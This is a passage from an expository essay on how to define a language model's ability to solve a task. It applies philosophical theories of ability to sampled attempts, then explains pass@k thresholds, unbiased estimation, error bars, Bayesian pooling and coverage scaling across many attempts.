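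A weaker theory than any of these treats ability as bare possibility, so a person can do whatever is compatible with their nature and circumstances. Mandelkern rejects it because it makes Susie's boast clearly true. The table applies all five views to attempts with p = 0.001 and a truly random choice of tokens. It omits the reading in which "was able to" only reports what happened.

| View | Before attempt 613: "can solve it on this attempt" | After 613 succeeds: "was able to solve it on attempt 613" | After 612 has failed: "was able to solve it on attempt 612" |
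|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny | false | false | false |
| Santorio | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
| Boylan | indeterminate | true | false |
| Mandelkern | 0.1% likely to be true | true | false |
| Bare possibility | true | true | true |

### Whether the random draw belongs to the model

Sampling software usually calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed and identical arithmetic, attempt 613 would come out the same every time, so its outcome is settled before it runs. On Boylan's account, the model could solve the problem on attempt 613 all along and could never solve it on attempt 612, though nobody knew this. This doesn't affect Mandelkern's 0.1%, since his argument works equally well if the probability only reflects what people don't know.

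Seeds also give "can" a second meaning, which Mandelkern illustrates with a lottery. Louise can afford one ticket, and there are a thousand numbers. If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the chance that she can win is one in a thousand. If her options are to buy ticket 1, ticket 2 and so on, she can certainly win, because she is free to buy the winning ticket. Similarly, someone with a thousand seeds, exactly one of which leads to a correct solution, can certainly get the solution in the second sense, but doesn't know which seed to use. Unlike Louise, they may be able to try all thousand, and they will then find the solution if they have a verifier that recognises it.

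The network computes the probabilities and separate software picks the tokens, so in that sense the random draw is outside the model. On Santorio's account, this puts the model in the beginner's position, because its state isn't enough to guarantee a correct solution. But the random numbers don't explain why the success rate is one in a thousand. Codex's success rate varied widely across exercises even though the software drew tokens at random for all of them, and tokens drawn without a model would almost never form a correct answer. Changing the model can change the underlying rate, whereas changing the seed only changes which attempts succeed.

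It therefore seems right to treat the rate as a disposition of the model under the stated settings. Luck explains only why the success came on attempt 613 rather than, say, attempt 200. A lottery is different because a ticket has the same chance of winning whoever holds it. A model can also have the disposition without ever succeeding, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A model with p = 0.001 can easily fail on all of its first thousand attempts.

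Low odds alone don't make a success a fluke. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, distinguishes flukes from successes that are merely surprising. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die and win unless your number comes up. You will probably win, but only by luck. But a nervous dancer may expect to get a difficult move wrong at a recital, and it is no fluke if she gets it right. Kirley's main example is a man who has one try at making ten carbon copies by pressing hard on the top sheet. He doesn't know whether the writing is reaching the bottom of the stack. If it does, Kirley argues, his success is evidence of an ability he could use again in similar circumstances.

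Attempt 613 is hard to classify in these terms. The model would succeed again under the same conditions, but only about once in every 1,000 attempts. Kirley roughly defines a fluke as achieving an aim that was not fully in one's power to achieve. By that definition, attempt 613 looks like a fluke, even though it results from a stable disposition.

### A success that never recurs

Kenny's darts player hits the bullseye once in his life. Mandelkern's Susie hits it about once in every thousand throws. Further sampling can show which of them a model resembles. If its true success rate is 0.001, the chance that another 10,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000, so a run of failures that long would be strong evidence that the true rate is much lower.

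Testing a person this way is harder, because practice and fatigue change how they throw. A model with fixed weights and settings has the same probability of success, p, on attempt 613 as on attempt 1. If it really produced a correct solution under those settings, p is above zero and it can in principle succeed again. If no second success appears however long the sampling goes on, p may be too low for anyone to see another, or something may have been different about attempt 613, such as a verifier error or an unnoticed change in the set-up.

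Whether a success recurs also depends on how one describes it. The model will probably never produce the exact text of attempt 613 again, but if p is 0.001, it will produce a correct solution to the problem about once in a thousand attempts. The same difference explains why Boylan's player hitting one particular region out of a million is unimpressive. Nobody picked out that region until the dart landed, whereas the researchers chose the problem and the verifier before the model's first attempt.

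Even if Success is true, it sets a very low standard for ability. A program that picked tokens at random and happened to produce a correct solution would have been able to produce it on that attempt, in the same sense as the model. The two differ in how often they would produce a correct solution again.

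## Ability as a rate of success, and where to set the threshold

Some philosophers define an ability by how often someone would succeed. On the "success view", which Jaster (2020) defends in *Agents' Abilities*, you are able to do something if you do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which you intend to do it. For example, a darts player can hit the bullseye if she hits it in enough of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The definition leaves open which situations are relevant and what proportion is enough.

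Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. She distinguishes it from the track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded, which is only evidence for the rate. A model that has failed 612 times and then succeeded has a track record of 1 in 613, but on her view its ability depends on p. It is hard to say how to count possible situations for a person, but a language model's sampling settings determine which outputs are possible and how likely each is.

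Abilities also come in degrees. Jaster grades them by reliability, as when one archer hits the target more often than another, and by achievement, as when one pianist plays a piece better than another. She roughly models the degree of an ability as a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend on what people care about at the time. A pass-or-fail verifier measures only reliability.

Context also decides how high a success rate is enough. In Jaster's example, a very poor driver can truly say that she can drive when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and that she can't when the car has to cross a crowded city. So two people who agree that p is 0.001 can disagree about whether the model "can" solve the problem without either being wrong.

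### Which situations count

Fred is good at handstands but has a broken arm. Jaster says he still has the general ability to do a handstand but lacks the specific one. To judge the general ability, we hold his balance and muscles fixed and let temporary facts vary, including the broken arm. To judge the specific ability, we hold the broken arm fixed too. If we hold every fact fixed, only the actual situation remains, so the success rate is either 0 or 100%. Jaster calls an ability judged this way a "particular ability", and a single intentional success proves it. On her view, the Success principle therefore holds only for particular abilities.

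The same choice arises with a language model:

| What stays the same | What varies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| model, problem, prompt, settings and random seed | nothing | 0 or 1 |
| model, problem, prompt and settings | seed | p |
| model and problem | seed, wording of the prompt, settings | p averaged over wordings and settings |
| model | all of these, and the problem within one kind | pass@1 for that kind of problem, averaged over wordings and settings |

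Recent formal definitions of capability tend to fall towards the bottom of the table. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over both questions and prompts, and requires the result to hold under small changes to either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. It warns against treating a single failure as a lack of capability, because the cause may be an unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer. One success is equally weak evidence about a whole group. But when testing whether a model can prove one particular conjecture, there is no group to average over, so a rate can come only from repeated attempts and reworded prompts.

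### Objections to the success view

On an older theory, you can do whatever you would do if you intended to. Jaster's counterexample is Betty, who is in a coma. If Betty intended to raise her arm, she would have to be awake, and she would then raise it, so the theory implies that she can raise it now. Jaster avoids this result by counting only situations in which Betty is in the coma as relevant. Betty never intends to raise her arm in those situations, so there is no sufficient proportion of successes.

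The older theory also has trouble with a golfer whose putt the wind blows off course. He intended to sink it and didn't, although he is able to sink such putts. On the success view, this miss is only one of many possible situations, most of them with different wind, and it counts no more than any other.

Kenny's card example, in which someone draws blind from a shuffled pack, also looks different on this view. She almost always succeeds if she intends to draw a card that is either red or black, but only half the time if she intends to draw a particular colour. If ability requires succeeding more than half the time, she is able to draw a red-or-black card but isn't able to draw a red one or a black one. In the same way, a model can reliably produce some text without being able to produce any particular text.

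In a harder case, Peter can play the middle part of "Für Elise" without mistakes, but only as part of the whole piece. When he intends to play just the middle part, he fails. Jaster responds with a weaker version of her definition, which requires only that some intention lead to success often enough, even if it is an intention to do something else. A language model might similarly fail when the prompt asks for one step of a proof, but get that step right whenever the prompt asks for the whole proof. It would have the ability to produce the step only in the weaker sense.

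Jaster uses intentions rather than attempts in her definition to avoid a regress. If trying is itself an action, then on the success view, being able to try would mean trying often enough when you try to try. An intention is a state, not an action, so the regress doesn't start. This solution is less helpful for language models, since it is unclear whether they have intentions.

Even if p is a disposition of the model, it is unclear whether any success rate amounts to an ability. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, argues that neither of the two leading ways of equating abilities with dispositions works in general. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, examine accounts based on dispositions to do something when one tries, and then accounts based on success. They conclude that principled differences between abilities and dispositions prevent any dispositional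 account from working.

Abilities seem to put the agent in control, and in *Adaptive abilities* Mayr and Vetter trace this to adaptivity, a feature of how people exercise their abilities. They say that most accounts of ability neglect adaptivity because those accounts consider only whether the agent succeeds in certain possible situations. If adaptivity means adjusting to what happens along the way, repeated sampling is not adaptive between attempts, because the model makes attempt 613 without using the 612 failures before it. But a model may notice a mistake and change course within one long attempt.

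### Trying without intentions

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have proposed a definition of ability for machine-learning models that doesn't require intentions. By their definition, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across queries for the task, it reliably succeeds if its output is "best explained by its being directed at" doing the task. A query is one instance of the task, such as a pair of numbers to add. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the sampling method.

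Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" when it is directed at a task, but they don't claim that it has a will. Their test is behavioural. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to always output 57 fails the first check, because its answer doesn't change with the numbers. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer can change when the sum doesn't.

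This test needs some adjustment for long sampled outputs. A model's proofs differ between attempts at the same prompt, so one has to compare many outputs from before each change with many from after it.

Two probabilities now determine p: the chance that the model tries, and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If it never succeeds without trying, p is their product. One success in a thousand could come from two very different models:

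- One makes a genuine attempt every time and gets it right once in a thousand tries. Under these conditions it doesn't succeed reliably when it tries, so it doesn't meet the definition.
- Another refuses 999 times out of a thousand and is always right when it does try. It meets the definition, although a thousand outputs would contain only about one try, which is very little evidence.

Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Collecting ten tries from the model that mostly refuses would take about 10,000 outputs, so looking for a better prompt makes more sense. In their view, putting worked examples in the prompt helps get a model to try, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success when it tries. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly reduces how often a model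 tries and leaves the underlying ability in place.

The model that always tries may also have the ability. The definition requires only that it succeed reliably under some conditions, and a different prompt might provide them. A success rate of 0.001 under one prompt shows that the model lacks the ability only if no other conditions would produce a much higher rate.

Harding and Sharadin don't put a number on "reliably". They say that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. Their account also faces a version of the coma patient problem. If training left a model that no prompt could get to try to produce hate speech, the model would seem to have lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The account could be amended to require that some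 suitable action be practically available to the model, and Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. The definition would then need a threshold for trying as well as one for succeeding.

### From a budget to a threshold

A sampling budget supplies the missing number. Suppose "can solve it" means that the model has at least a 50% chance of solving the problem within k attempts. By the formula for at least one success, the condition is:

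1 − (1 − p)^k ≥ 0.5

Rearranging gives (1 − p)^k ≤ 0.5, and taking the k-th root of both sides gives the smallest p that is enough:

p ≥ 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

For a required chance of 95%, 0.05 replaces 0.5 on the right.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Smallest p for a 50% chance | Smallest p for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 0.0030 |
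| 10,000 | 0.000069 | 0.00030 |

Choosing k means choosing a threshold on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For large k, a model needs a p of about 0.69/k to have a 50% chance of at least one success, and about 3/k to have a 95% chance. Allowing ten times as many attempts therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of ten. With 1,000 attempts, a model with p = 0.001 meets the 50% threshold but not the 95% one.

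A sampling budget can also set a strict standard. Requiring a 50% chance that all k attempts succeed sets the threshold for the per-attempt success rate p at 0.5^(1/k), which is about 0.92 for k = 8. Limiting the tokens, time or money for each attempt changes p rather than the threshold.

### The random typist

The random typist is a program that ignores its prompt and draws each token uniformly at random. Yue and colleagues grant that it would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular 200-token proof on any one attempt is about 1 in 10^940.

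If "can prove" means having at least a 50% chance with enough attempts, the random typist can prove every theorem with a proof that fits in its output. So can every language model whose sampling settings leave each token some probability, and all of these models would be able to prove the same theorems. Harding and Sharadin use a program of this kind to argue that ability requires reliability. They think the program is able to do very little.

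One fix is to cap k at the number of attempts somebody could afford. The cheapest software-repair attempts in Brown and colleagues' experiments cost 0.7 cents each, so seven million dollars would buy a billion attempts. A 50% chance of at least one success would then require a success rate of about 7 in 10 billion per attempt, and the random typist's rate is about 930 orders of magnitude lower. But the cap doesn't help when answers are short. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a success rate of 0.001 and reaches a 50% chance of at least one correct answer in 693 attempts.

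The cap also depends on prices. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the same money buys ten times as many, and the threshold falls to a tenth of what it was. An unchanged model would then gain new abilities, which is strange unless the abilities belong to the people who use it.

A comparison with chance excludes short answers that a model could simply guess. *The Master Key Hypothesis* requires performance significantly above a baseline. If the baseline for a number from 0 to 999 is random guessing, a model with p = 0.001 shows no ability. For long outputs, the baseline is far too easy to beat. A model with p = 10^−900 on the 200-token proof does better than the random typist by a factor of 10^40, but nobody will ever see it produce the proof. The cap excludes this case, so the cap and the baseline work better together. Under both, a rate of 0.001 counts as an ability if the output is a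 200-token proof, but not if it is a number from 0 to 999.

The strictest fix is to require reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the success rate. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success counts as statistically impossible. Above the upper one, the model has a stable capability and its successes are not "lucky guesses". The problems in between are the frontier of what the model is learning. A problem solved once in a thousand attempts falls into this middle group unless the upper threshold is very low. But the paper allows the upper threshold to be anything above 0 and up to 1, so requiring reliability doesn't by itself determine how high the success rate must be.

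A high threshold also excludes achievements that most people would count. GPT-6 Astra proved two of the open Erdős conjectures, each in one out of three attempts. Under a threshold of 0.9, it probably wouldn't count as able to prove them, even though it already has. People say a batter can hit home runs even though the best batters fail to hit one in most of their turns. High reliability is the right standard for someone who will rely on a single unchecked answer, but the cap and the baseline are enough for a proof that a computer can check.

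### Model, sampler and checker

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. A system draws up to 1,000 proofs from the model, runs each through a proof checker and returns the first that passes, which gives it a 63% chance of success per run. At a threshold of 50%, the system counts as able to prove the theorem, but the model alone does not. If the system had no checker and returned one of the 1,000 proofs at random, its chance of success would also be 0.1%.

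The random typist could also be part of such a system. With unlimited attempts and a checker, it would eventually find every proof that fits in its output, although it contributes only variety. To measure how much a model contributes, one can replace the model with the typist and keep the rest of the system the same. The system needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance of finding a proof with the model, and about 10^940 with the typist if the theorem has only one 200-token proof.

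Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the boundary between a model and the system around it is partly a matter of convention. They identify a language model with the function that scores possible next tokens, and treat the sampler as a background condition. If a thousand attempts and a checker also counted as background conditions, a model with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt would succeed 63% of the time under those conditions. But they say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it is better to regard the combination as a new model. On that view, the 63% success rate belongs to the combination.

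What counts as one attempt matters for agents, because an agent that can run a proof checker may write and discard hundreds of drafts within a single attempt. Its pass@1 then includes work that another evaluation would count as hundreds of attempts.

Adding parts to a model can also remove abilities. Harding and Sharadin describe a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together can't deliver them to a user. They also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself.

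Some disagreements about whether a model has an ability come from using different thresholds. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.6. Someone who asks once will say that training gave the model a new ability, while someone who can check a thousand attempts will say that the model already had it. They agree about both rates, so they can resolve the disagreement by stating their sampling budgets.

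Choosing a value of k doesn't settle disagreements about which conditions are relevant. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. A model might succeed with probability 10^−12 under every prompt anyone has tried and with probability 0.3 under one nobody has thought of.

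The philosophical dispute about control also remains. One system might find a proof by generating a thousand independent drafts until a checker accepts one, and another by correcting a single draft until it is right. If their success rates are equal, they are equally able on the success view, but anyone who thinks ability requires adaptivity has a reason to credit only the second with the ability.

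## Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

Every published pass@k is an estimate, because nobody can observe the per-attempt success rate p directly. The obvious method is to make exactly k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. This gives the right answer on average, but the estimate for each task can only be 0% or 100%. For a task with p = 0.2, the true pass@3 is 48.8%, and the estimate from three attempts has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues therefore made 200 attempts per problem, for values of k up to 100, and calculated pass@k from the number of successes.

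### The standard estimator

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Any k of those attempts, chosen without looking at the results, are k independent attempts, so the chance that they include a success is exactly pass@k. Choosing one such group would waste the other attempts, so the estimator averages over every possible group of k. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) groups in all, and C(n−c, k) of them consist entirely of failures, so the share with at least one success is:

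1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three attempts, of which 56 contain only failures. The pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@k. Each group's expected value is the true pass@k, so the average over all groups has the same expected value. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this short proof. Chen and colleagues had already proved the result by summing over the binomial distribution of the number of successes.

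For n = 200 and k = 100, the number of groups has 59 digits, so software avoids calculating it. The code in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, multiplies the terms 1 − k/i for every i from n−c+1 to n, which gives the share of groups that contain only failures. In the example, that is (1 − 3/9) × (1 − 3/10), or 46.7%.

### Why the simpler formula comes out too low

Estimating p by c/n and putting that into the formula for independent attempts is equivalent to drawing k of the n attempts with replacement. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 48.8%. The same attempt may be drawn twice, and drawing a failure again adds no new chance of success. Only 720 of the 1,000 possible draws consist of three different attempts.

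Confusingly, 48.8% is also the true pass@3 of a task with p = 0.2. But ten attempts at such a task produce exactly two successes only 30% of the time, and bias concerns the average over all the results that might have occurred:

| Successes in 10 attempts | How often, if p = 0.2 | Standard estimator of pass@3 | c/n in the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
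| 2 | 30.2% | 53.3% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 91.7% or more | 87.5% or more |
| Average | | 48.8% | 45.1% |

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the pass@k estimate by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

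The bias is worse when successes are rare. For p = 0.01, the true pass@100 is 63%, but the simple formula averages about 47% with 100 attempts and 60% with 500. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k. They point out that this makes comparisons unfair, since a model can appear better just because someone sampled it more.

The standard estimator needs n to be at least k, because otherwise there are no groups of k to count. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is less than k. This is because the average of any quantity calculated from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimates for k above n therefore need further assumptions about success rates. When n equals k, there is only one group, so the estimate is again a yes or a no. *Locally Confident,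 Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that don't write strictly from left to right, recommends an n of two to four times k.

### The error on a single task

Groups drawn from the same n attempts overlap, so averaging over 120 of them is worth much less than averaging over 120 fresh ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the exact variance by considering two groups of k drawn at random. Let w(r) be the probability that they have exactly r attempts in common:

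w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)

Two such groups contain 2k − r different attempts between them, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If they had no attempts in common, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The variance of the estimator is the difference between the two, multiplied by w(r) and summed over r from 1 to k:

Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

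For a problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.2 per sample, the unbiased estimate of pass@3 from n = 10 samples has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard deviation is 50 points for an estimate from a single group of three samples, and 29 points for the average of three separate groups of three.

In practice p is unknown, so one puts c/n in its place and calls the result the standard error. This breaks down when all the attempts fail or all succeed, because the calculated error is then zero, although ten failures don't prove that p is zero. (How small p must be after a run of failures is a separate calculation.)

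It is safer to find an interval for p first and then convert both ends to pass@k. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a Bayesian version of this for a single question. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, then after 2 successes and 8 failures p has a Beta(3, 9) distribution. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for p is wide, from 0.06 to 0.52, which corresponds to a pass@3 between 17% and 89%.

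### Few attempts and few tasks

Averaging over many tasks reduces this error. For MBPP, a set of 974 programming problems, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* calculates worst-case 95% margins of 1.4 percentage points in one setting and 2.0 in another. Under the same settings, a benchmark of 30 problems would have worst-case margins of about 8 and 11 points.

These margins cover only the noise from making few attempts. If the score is meant to describe tasks of that kind in general, the choice of tasks is a second source of error. For M tasks with n attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is:

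(variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × n)

More attempts shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more tasks.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* illustrates this with 20 simulated tasks, 20 attempts at each and an average success rate of 48%. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points from the attempts alone and 7.3 points with the choice of tasks included. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of nearly three for a claim about tasks in general. The same evaluation therefore supports two 95% intervals:

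| Claim | Interval for the average success rate |
|---|---|
| how the model does on these 20 tasks | 44% to 52% |
| how the model does on tasks like these | 34% to 63% |

The procedure for pass@k is the same. For the first interval, we add up the variances of each task's estimate, divide by M squared and take the square root to get the standard error. For the second, the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates across tasks divided by the square root of M. This includes both sources of error, because both make the estimates vary between tasks. Each interval's margin is 1.96 times its standard error.

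That last step relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages over many tasks roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The 2025 paper also left open how to construct such an interval for pass@k. The newer variance formulas provide a way to do so, but an interval from 20 tasks is still rough.

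The second interval also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population. The 68 Erdős conjectures were hand-picked, so a result on them applies mainly to those 68, no matter how many attempts are made at each.

### Pooling information across tasks

Making several times k attempts at every task is expensive, especially when each attempt is a long agent run. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues cite the cost of testing the most advanced systems as one reason to use hierarchical Bayesian models, which can improve the estimate for each task by using the results on all of them.

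In such a model, each task has its own p, drawn from a prior distribution that all the tasks share. The number of successes on the task then follows a binomial distribution with that p. A common prior is a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β act like numbers of successes and failures seen in advance. The "empirical Bayes" version fits α and β to the results on the whole benchmark. After c successes in n attempts, the distribution of p for a task becomes Beta(α + c, β + n − c).

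The estimate of pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. A lemma in *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on selecting problems for reinforcement learning, leads to an exact formula. The estimate is 1 minus the average probability that all k attempts fail, which is a product of k fractions. The first fraction is (β + n − c)/(α + β + n), and each later one adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of the previous one.

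Suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, so that the average success rate is 10%. A task with 2 successes in 10 attempts then gets a pass@3 of 40%, compared with 53% from the standard estimator. A task with no successes gets 9% instead of 0%. The fitted model moves both estimates towards the benchmark average, which adds some bias to each but reduces noise.

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) tested estimators of this kind on three sets of programming problems, CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. The results depended on task difficulty, and the methods involved trade-offs at low pass@1. Adding zero inflation, a separate probability that p is exactly 0, was particularly useful where many tasks had success rates close to zero. If the prior in the example also gave each task a 30% chance of being impossible, ten failures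 would raise that chance to 44%, and the estimated pass@3 would be 5% instead of 9%.

Before anyone sees the data, the choice to include zero inflation in the prior determines whether the estimate allows for tasks that the model can never solve. Under a plain Beta prior, p is above zero for every task, so the predicted pass@k approaches 100% with enough attempts, however many failures came before.

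*Few Trials, Many Metrics* uses mixtures of Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard tasks. It judges estimates made from few trials by comparing them with reference values from 80 recorded trials per task.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), go further and recommend replacing pass@k. They rank models by a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success rate, and declare a difference only when the models' credible intervals don't overlap. In simulations and on four recent sets of competition problems, their rankings stabilized with fewer samples than pass@k rankings did. This is good evidence for using their method to rank models by success rate. Pass@k is still useful, though, because two models with the same average success rate can have very different chances of solving each task at least once in k attempts.

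Pooling can mislead about individual tasks. In the example, the 9% estimate for a task the model never solved comes entirely from other tasks. Pooling may improve the average over the benchmark, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the 9% estimate is weak evidence that the model can solve that particular task. Pooling can also make an estimate too low. If the model solved one unusual task in all ten attempts, the same prior would put its success rate at 70%.

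*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments in general, describes the same problem. Pooling works best when the true values plausibly come from a common distribution and there are enough groups to estimate its spread, but it can underestimate a group far better than the rest. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared methods for estimating success rates during training. The paper's own estimator, which treats each prompt separately, had a smaller error than a Beta prior shared across prompts, but it reached its lowest error only with the right setting of a parameter that the shared prior doesn't need.

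### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and share the same p, which requires a fixed prompt, sampling settings, token limit and scorer. The standard estimator also requires n to be fixed in advance. If sampling stops at the first success, c/n is too high on average. For p = 0.001, it averages about 0.007, seven times the true rate. So if sampling stopped at a first success on attempt 613, 1/613 is a biased estimate of p. A Bayesian distribution for p does not depend on the stopping rule in this way. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) can therefore stop sampling a task once the model's results on it are consistent, and end the evaluation once the interval for the overall score is narrow enough.

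Repeated outputs may look like independent attempts when they aren't. If a server stores its first reply and returns it ten times, c is either 0 or 10, and the ten outputs contain no more information than one.

Jiang and colleagues describe a more drastic version of this mistake, which is to count test cases as attempts. The tests all run on the same program, so they give no information about whether another attempt would succeed. The score also depends on the number of tests, even when the same fraction pass: passing 2 of 5 gives a pass@5 of 1.000, while passing 4 of 10 gives 0.976. For three simulated agents, the mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.00 to 0.13 when attempts were counted correctly. Jiang and colleagues call the mistake current practice but name no published study that makes it.

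Changing the prompt can change p. Jiang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two system prompts that differed only in the agent's name. With eight attempts at each of ten tasks, the estimated pass@5 was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. The sample is small, but the result suggests that attempts under different prompts shouldn't be pooled.

*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for coding agents, estimates the chance that at least one of several different agents succeeds when each runs once. The estimate is 1 minus the product of the agents' observed failure rates. If one agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 10, the estimate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The simple formula is unbiased here because it uses each agent's failure rate only once.

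Evaluators overestimate pass@k under a token limit if they discard attempts that ran out of tokens. Suppose 3 of the 8 failures in the earlier example hit the limit. Dropping them leaves 2 successes in 7 attempts and raises the estimated pass@3 from 53% to 71%, but the higher figure no longer estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts under the limit succeeds.

The scorer has to apply the same definition of success throughout. In a small trial by Jiang and colleagues, a coding agent made one attempt at each of five real software repairs. Its repairs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but only one of the five passed them all. Scoring errors also add up over repeated attempts. If the scorer accepts 1% of wrong outputs, a model that never succeeds will have a measured pass@100 of 63%.

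## Predicting success at more attempts than were run

Predicting pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts made at each task requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed across the tasks. People want these predictions because attempts are expensive, and because a deployed model may get far more attempts at a task than could be run in any test.

### Coverage up to 10,000 attempts

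Most of this work uses data from Brown and colleagues, who measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. They ran 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, the set of software repairs. The table gives some of their results. MATH contains competition problems for school students, and CodeContests contains problems from programming contests.

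| Problems | Model | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |

On all five sets, the weaker models eventually solved more problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt per problem. Models generally solved more problems as attempts increased, except for the Pythia family on CodeContests. None of its eight models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training.

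The sampling temperature was 0.5 or 0.6 for mathematics and contest programming but 1.6 for the software repairs, where the team had first compared four temperatures on 50 of the test problems.

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, coverage rises in an S-shaped curve. Models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. So if one model needs ten times as many attempts to get from 20% to 40%, its relatives need roughly ten times as many too, though they start from different numbers. Brown and colleagues found that many of the curves roughly follow

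−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each curve. This is a power law in k. When coverage is close to 100%, −log(coverage) is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about 10^b. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, at 100 and 10,000 attempts, correspond to a b of about 0.54. The fit isn't always good. It was worst on problems that required formal proofs in Lean, and Brown and colleagues say that these curves are less exact than the scaling laws for training.

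### Why the average follows a power law

On a single task, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially, not as a power law. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the average of these exponential curves across tasks falls much more slowly because of the hardest tasks.

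After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly hasn't solved those with p well below 1/k. The share of tasks still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks slowly as k grows, the average failure rate also falls slowly, even though the failure rate on each individual task falls exponentially.

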